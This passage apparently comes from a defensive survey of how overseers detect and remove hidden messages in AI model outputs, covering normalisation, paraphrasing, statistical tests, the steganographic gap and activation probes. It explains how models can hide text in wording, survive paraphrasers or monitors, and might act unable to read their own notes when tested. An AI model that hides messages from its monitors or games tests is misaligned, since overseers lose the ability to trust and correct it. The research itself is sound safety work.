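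Shuffling the dates is a sound test of a fixed list, but it can't correct for choices the compiler made in drawing up the list. A rabbi may have several titles, nicknames and spellings, and Hebrew has more than one way to write a date. Suppose the compiler could reasonably include or omit each of 16 doubtful names. There are then 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists. If each were a separate try, about one would reach the one-in-50,000 level by luck. The lists overlap, so they aren't separate tries, but a compiler doesn't have to search them all. Keeping each doubtful name that improves the result would move the score toward that level.

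Bar-Natan and McKay (1997) showed in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"* that this could happen in practice. They made their own choices about the rabbis' names and found the same phenomenon in the novel, while making, by their own account, a "smaller or equal number of mistakes". They used a Hebrew translation, as Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay explain in their magazine article *The Torah Codes*. Since nobody believes that the translator encoded the lives of rabbis, the method must be able to produce such a result without a code.

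By then Michael Drosnin's book *The Bible Code* had made the idea famous. Drosnin said he would believe his critics when they found the assassination of a prime minister encoded in *Moby-Dick*. McKay searched the novel and found several assassinations, including Indira Gandhi's.

McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues published the full reply, *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, in 1999. They concluded that the 1994 result merely reflected the choices made in designing the experiment and collecting the data. They also ran many new experiments, and none detected the effect.

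Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, looked for traces of such choices in a related experiment by the original team. They varied the sample in many ways, and the result almost always got weaker. If there had been no code and the choices had been innocent, small changes should have strengthened the result about as often as they weakened it. They concluded that somebody had tuned the sample, and showed that tuning alone could produce results like the original ones.

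A believer could answer that the original choices were the correct ones, so any change would weaken the result. This is hard to refute from the variations alone, which is why the new experiments and the result from *War and Peace* are so important. The critics could also explain the result for the rabbis without showing that anyone had cheated, because people can make favourable choices without realising it.

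A monitor that looks for messages in an AI model's drawings can choose which objects to read, which property to measure, where the alphabet starts and which odd spellings to accept. If it can also choose what counts as a message after seeing the letters, a low calculated probability that the message arose by chance is weak evidence that the model put it there. One check is to fix the rule and then apply it to drawings that can't contain a message from the model, such as old illustrations by people. If the monitor finds just as many messages there, it is reading chance patterns.

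### When almost every artifact is harmless

A monitor with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real messages are rare. Suppose it checks ten million artifacts a day, and 100 of them contain a message. If it detects 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other artifacts, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

In general, if π is the share of artifacts with a message, *s* the share of those that the monitor finds, and *f* its rate of false readings, the share of alarms that are correct is

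π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here π = 0.00001, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001, so about 0.9% of alarms, or one in 112, point to a real message. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate of false readings would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

Nobody knows what share of artifacts carry hidden messages, so the 100 in this example is an assumption. If the real number is lower, a larger share of the alarms are false, and if it is zero, all of them are, including any that look convincing.

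The monitor could avoid most false alarms by reporting only messages of, say, 15 characters or more that it can decode exactly. It would report Fable's sentence about the monster and the moonshine module if it found the rule, but would ignore every short signal. A single bit, such as a comma before "and" in every list, can't stand out in one document, since every writer either uses the comma or doesn't.

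Such a signal could be visible only across many documents. Suppose an agent writes 20 summaries, and the comma appears in exactly those written after one of its tests failed. If each summary were equally likely to include the comma or not, this match would occur by chance about once in a million times. That figure is valid only if the checker decided beforehand to compare the comma with the failed tests. A checker who compared it with 1,000 different facts and reported the best match would find one this good in about one of every 1,000 such searches, even if the agent was sending no signal.

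## Removing and detecting hidden signals

An overseer can stop a hidden message without finding it. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) describes how postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random, in case they held a secret. A censor who does this accuses nobody, so he raises no false alarms, but he also damages innocent letters.

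### Rewriting an artifact in a standard form

Normalisation rewrites an artifact in one standard form, which removes optional differences. If a sender could choose among several options at some place, and the normalising program always writes the same one, that place now carries log₂(1) = 0 bits.

To normalise text, a program first replaces look-alike characters with common ones and deletes invisible characters that the script doesn't need. It then reduces every run of spaces to a single space and uses one style each for apostrophes, dashes and bullets. Finally, it formats the headings and lists from a template.

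An automatic formatter standardizes the layout of code. Function order and variable names need separate rules, such as sorting functions alphabetically where the language allows it.

For an SVG drawing, the program rebuilds the file from its visible shapes. It leaves out comments and hidden shapes, joins lines split for no visible reason, and writes every number to the same precision. The positions of the visible shapes can still carry a signal, so the program also has to round them to a coarse grid or shift each shape by a random amount. Rounding is the weaker method, because a sender who knows the grid can place shapes exactly on it, and rounding won't move them.

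The equivalent for sound is re-timing. A program can set the pauses in a recording to standard lengths, or a different speech system can read the transcript aloud. Morse code tolerates imprecise timing, so to remove it the program would have to lengthen some dots or shorten some dashes by more than the length of a dot.

### How far the stars would have to move

The levels in Fable's star alphabet are five units apart, so rounding corrects errors of up to 2.5 units. Let a program move every star up or down by a random amount of at most *D* units, with all amounts equally likely. If *D* is less than 2.5, every letter survives. Beyond that, the chance of reading a letter correctly is

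2.5 / *D*.

With *D* = 5, the chance of reading a character correctly is one half. The T at 130 can land anywhere from 125 to 135, so the reader may take it for an S or a U. The chance of reading all 40 characters correctly is (1/2)⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

But a persistent reader can try both nearby levels instead of rounding to one. After a shift of up to five units, each star lies between two levels, either of which could be the original. That leaves 2⁴⁰ possible strings, almost none of which are English. If English carries at most two bits per character, the original sentence is almost certainly the only readable one. The shifts would have to reach at least about 17 units before other readable sentences began to fit.

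The sender can also prepare for the shifts by spacing the levels 2*D* apart. For shifts of up to five units, the levels need to be ten units apart, and the sky still has room for 14 of them. Each star then carries log₂(14) ≈ 3.8 bits instead of 4.8. To make it possible to confuse any two levels, the program would have to move stars by more than 65 units, half the height of the scale, which would effectively redraw the sky.

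Rearranging the stars in a picture of the sky does no harm unless they were meant to show a real constellation. Most artifacts can't be changed so freely. If a bolt hole in a technical drawing moves by five units, the bolt no longer fits, and if the top of a bar in a chart moves, the chart shows the wrong value. A template that gives all text the same emphasis would remove the bold type that biased the supplier comparison, but also the red heading in the inspection report. Standard speech timing would remove the stress on "should" that warned a listener about the backup.

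An overseer can sometimes avoid this trade-off by taking the choice away from the model. For example, the model can supply the numbers while a trusted program draws the chart by fixed rules. This is close to Lampson's full remedy for leaks through a bill.

### A text hidden inside another text

Normalisation does not change the wording, which can hide a lot of information. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) presents a method for hiding one text inside another with the same number of tokens. In one example, a recipe for roast boar conceals a political attack on Julius Caesar.

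At each point in a text, a language model can rank every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. One method hides a text by recording the rank of each of its tokens, then having the model write on another topic using tokens with the same ranks. For example, "The current government has repeatedly failed" has the ranks 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. When the model writes a recipe with those ranks, it produces "How lovely served with sweet roasted". Somebody with the same model and the secret prompt can reverse the process.

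To check whether the results were plausible, Norelli and Bronstein collected 1,000 Reddit posts, cut each to 85 tokens, and hid each of three posts in 100 new texts. The model Llama 3 8B assigned the new texts probabilities within the range of those it assigned to the real posts. This is a lenient test, because Reddit posts vary widely. An attentive reader might question the instruction in the boar recipe to "Pre-pound the garlic herb crêotes".

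The new texts were also less probable, on average, than the posts they concealed. After "Gaius Julius" almost any writer would continue with "Caesar", but the method picks that word only if the next rank is 1. In an article from the *Economist*, only about 40% of the tokens had that rank. Someone with both texts can therefore usually use a model to identify the original, but a monitor normally has only one.

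Decoding is fragile. Each rank depends on all the words before it, so replacing one word near the start should garble much of what follows. The sender and receiver must also run the same model under identical conditions, and even a different type of graphics processor can cause errors.

### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing is the matching defence against signals hidden in wording. A second model rewrites the text while trying to keep its meaning. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested this against the strongest codes they could build, some adapted from watermarks. In most of the tests, GPT-4 hid random bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 reworded it, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. The researchers chose a weaker model for the rewording because a model that can read a code might also preserve it.

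Rewording almost always cut the hidden information to less than two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a four-letter secret (19 bits) would take about a thousand words to send. But this figure is an average, and by the researchers' formula, a code would also score about two bits per answer if it delivered a 30-bit message intact in one of every 12 answers and failed completely in the rest. A sender who could repeat the message often enough would still get it through.

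Invented acronyms survived best, because GPT-3.5 could not distinguish them from real ones and so copied them. Roger and Greenblatt added a check that penalised suspicious-looking answers, which ruled out the blatant cases, but a version of the code designed to pass the check still delivered two bits on average.

The rewording did little harm to solutions to maths problems, but it lowered the quality score of answers to general requests by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt expected it to work less well where exact wording matters, as in a poem. They also saw difficulties with programs, since a weak model may be unable to determine whether two function calls can be safely swapped, or how to replace a large prime number that might itself encode a message.

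Later tests are less encouraging. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models trained against a paraphraser still learned to pass hidden information when the training was intensive enough. The paper suggests training a model with one paraphraser and then using a very different one, which might disrupt a code suited to the first.

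Anwar and colleagues trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications, using six different codes. The same model then read each summary and decided whether to accept the application, and the correct decision depended on nationality. Before any rewording, the model was always right, whereas guessing would score 50%. The table gives its accuracy after the summaries were reworded by a mild paraphraser and by one instructed to disrupt every possible code.

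| What carried the nationality | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risks | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

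The last two codes survived because their signal is in the meaning, which a paraphraser is supposed to keep. The 38% is less reassuring than it looks, because a reader who reversed every decision would score 62%.

The result for headings is the most useful in practice. The mild paraphraser left the signal in their capitalisation intact, but a short program that puts every heading in the same case would erase it without changing any figures. An overseer should therefore normalise a document with code before paraphrasing it, instead of relying on a language model to do both.

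The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content. A model compared samples of the paraphrased summaries with the originals and rated 16% of the aggressive paraphraser's as degraded, against 3% of the mild one's. The aggressive paraphraser changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and "12 years" into "a decade and a half".

These results weaken earlier evidence that models' reasoning contains no codes, because some of that evidence came from rewording the reasoning and looking for a difference. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, training one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version. Anwar and colleagues object that if both copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or the rewording may have preserved it. If the second copy does worse, the rewording may have removed a code or simply damaged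 the reasoning. However, Anwar and colleagues planted their six codes themselves, and codes that arise on their own in training could be easier to disrupt.

### Comparison with ordinary artifacts

An overseer can't learn from removal whether a model tried to hide something. The traditional way to find out is to collect artifacts known to be innocent, measure how often each feature occurs in them, and check whether the suspect artifacts differ.

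Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave this comparison a precise form, which he had first presented in 1998. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender produces the artifact *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a sender with a hidden message does. The relative entropy between them, in bits, is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

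where the sum covers every possible artifact. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If it equals *ε*, a checker who never accuses an innocent sender must miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^−*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the checker misses at least 93% of them.

The transcribers mentioned earlier type a curly apostrophe 1% of the time. If a sender uses curly ones 50% of the time, the relative entropy is about 0.92 bits per apostrophe. If the sender uses them only 2% of the time, it falls to about 0.0045 bits, roughly 200 times less. In a song with 22 apostrophes, this second sender and an honest transcriber will both most likely use no curly ones. In 2,200 apostrophes, the honest transcriber would use about 22 curly ones and the sender about 44, a difference a checker could notice.

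Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if the relative entropy between the distributions of carriers with and without a hidden message is zero, which means the distributions are identical. Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message.

Language models make this feasible because they assign a probability to every possible next token. An encrypted message looks like a string of random bits. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 50% and two others 25% each. If the sender writes the first word when the next two bits of the message are 00 or 01, the second for 10 and the third for 11, each word appears exactly as often as it would without a message.

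Such a link is a coupling, a way of linking two random quantities that leaves the probabilities of each unchanged. In 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), they also proved that the coupling with the lowest entropy, meaning the tightest link, carries the most information. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) says they tested the approach with the language model GPT-2 and with WaveRNN, which generates sound. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the approach makes some decoding errors and needs a lot of computation when the vocabulary is as large as a language model's.

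Perfect security also depends on what counts as ordinary. Cachin gives the example of an encrypted message, which is perfectly hidden among random bits, although no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Similarly, a message that is invisible in GPT-2's writing may stand out in a letter supposedly written by a person. This mismatch is less useful for detecting hidden messages from an AI system, because readers already expect its output to look like a model's.

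A universal detector is also unlikely. Hopper and colleagues proved that messages can be hidden from any checker with realistic computing power if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern encryption depends on them. The proof assumes that the sender can draw freely on a varied source of ordinary messages, which a language model can do more easily than a person writing letters.

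### Why removal can work where detection cannot

A hidden signal can be removed even if the artifact carrying it is statistically indistinguishable from an innocent one. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who can replace every message with a fresh one from the same source destroys whatever was hidden. For example, a program could delete the 40 stars from Fable's picture and draw 40 new ones at random heights. The new heights would be independent of the old ones, so they would carry no information about the hidden sentence.

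A warden who can make only limited changes is less able to block hidden messages. Hopper and colleagues proved that a sender who knows the limits can still get a message through, although they consider their most general method impractical. Spacing the star levels further apart is a simple version of the same idea. The warden's success depends on how much of an artifact can be replaced without spoiling it, which is nearly everything in a starry sky but very little in an engineering drawing.

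### Measuring who benefits from a text

Even a perfectly hidden message has to be useful to somebody. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure what readers do with a text, not what it looks like. They give the intended reader and a comparable monitor the same task, first without the text and then with it. If *U* is a reader's score, for instance its accuracy, the benefit of the text to that reader is

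*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without it).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two benefits:

*Δ* = *I*(intended reader) − *I*(monitor).

The normalised gap is *Δ* divided by the intended reader's benefit. It is 0 when the monitor gains as much as the intended reader and 1 when the monitor gains nothing.

In one test, the researchers trained models to use code words in Skaf and colleagues' coin task. One model used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, and its notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A monitor that had learned no code words gained only about 4 points from the notes, a normalised gap of 0.92. The gap was 0.29 for a monitor that knew only "Sun" and "Moon", and close to zero when the monitor and the intended reader were the same model. In a similar test, giving the monitor more time to think also narrowed the gap, because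 it worked out the code more often.

The method detected all six codes in the loan summaries, including the two that paraphrasing barely affected. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap, for the headings, arose partly because the monitor had trouble with the unfamiliar style of those summaries. When the monitor first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2% and the gap fell to about 35 points. A large gap can therefore mean that the monitor is weak, and Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several monitors.

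Openly slanted writing produces no gap, so a gap of zero rules out a private advantage but not deception. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. The trained model and an ordinary one predicted the resulting decisions from the summaries equally well, with about 88% accuracy. The comparison of the two suppliers would probably pass this test too, because its bars mislead everybody.

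The result also depends on the task. When the researchers scrambled the letters in some written reasoning but left the digits alone, the gap was near zero for solving the maths problem and large for finding remarks about being tested. An overseer will miss the message if they pick the wrong task or stop watching before the reader acts on it. A model could also respond as if it can't interpret its own notes when the task looks like a test.

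Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to improve paraphrasing. They rewarded a small model for rewording the coin notes in ways that shrank the gap without changing the intended reader's answer. The rewording nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the notes understandable to the monitor rather than destroying them.

### Looking inside the model

When a model leaks a secret through its wording, the secret has to pass through the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) looked for the secret in these activations in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*. They started with the leaking models from TrojanStego and made the code harder for outsiders to work out by basing it on the model's own representation of words and a secret random seed. This also made the leak more reliable, raising the share of secrets that arrived intact from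 17% to 30% in one version of Llama 8B.

Comparing a suspect model's output with the original model's is a poor test for hidden signals, because any further training changes the output. Westphal and colleagues' own models hid one bit per token, but they calculated that a code could carry ten bits per token while adding only about 0.04 bits of relative entropy. Their calculation favors the attacker by assuming that the token the code requires is always the model's second choice. This would rarely be true, because a ten-bit code divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups.

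The researchers then ran the altered models and the originals on 1,000 prompts that each contained a different secret, and trained probes on the activations. One kind of probe, meant for a defender who knows the code, predicts each of the 32 hidden bits. With most codes, it was right 95% to 100% of the time at the last layer of the altered models, compared with about 60% for the originals. These probes may add little, because a defender who knows the code could apply it to the output.

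The other kind does not need the code. It predicts a numerical representation of the secret and is scored by how similar the prediction is to the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. For one version of Llama, the score rose from 0.18 in the original model to 0.51 in the altered one. A quarter of that version's training data was ordinary examples, which repaired much of the damage that learning the code did to the model's other abilities, so an attacker had good reason to build it. The bit probes still worked on models trained this way, scoring at least 96% in 15 of 16 cases.

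As a control, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The bit probes then distinguished altered models from originals in only three of eight cases. The probes that predict the secret still scored higher on the altered models, except for the versions of Ministral in which training had changed all the weights. This suggests that the activations can reveal a leak even when the text does not.

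To train such probes, a defender has to plant known secrets, and so must guess what kind of information the model might leak. The researchers also warn that attackers may find ways to train models that evade the probes.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | What the overseer needs | Against a perfectly hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The source, or a format that a program can rebuild | Works if the program replaces the choices that carry it |
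| Paraphrasing | The text and a trusted model | Works on much of the wording, but not on the meaning |
| Statistical comparison | A clean baseline of innocent artifacts | Fails |
| Steganographic gap | The intended reader, a comparable monitor and a task with known answers | Works if the message helps with that task |
| Activation probes | The model's internals, a clean copy of the original model and planted secrets | May work, but the evidence covers one type of leak |

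A company that uses another developer's model remotely usually has no access to the model's internals and no clean baseline. It can still normalise the outputs and paraphrase the parts where exact wording doesn't matter. The model's developer can use all five methods, and is often the only one who can run the probes.

Normalising an artifact also destroys evidence. A model that hides messages in the spacing of its reports will look innocent to anyone who sees only the normalised copies. The overseer should therefore pass on the normalised version but store the original, so that an investigator who later learns of a code can check it for messages.
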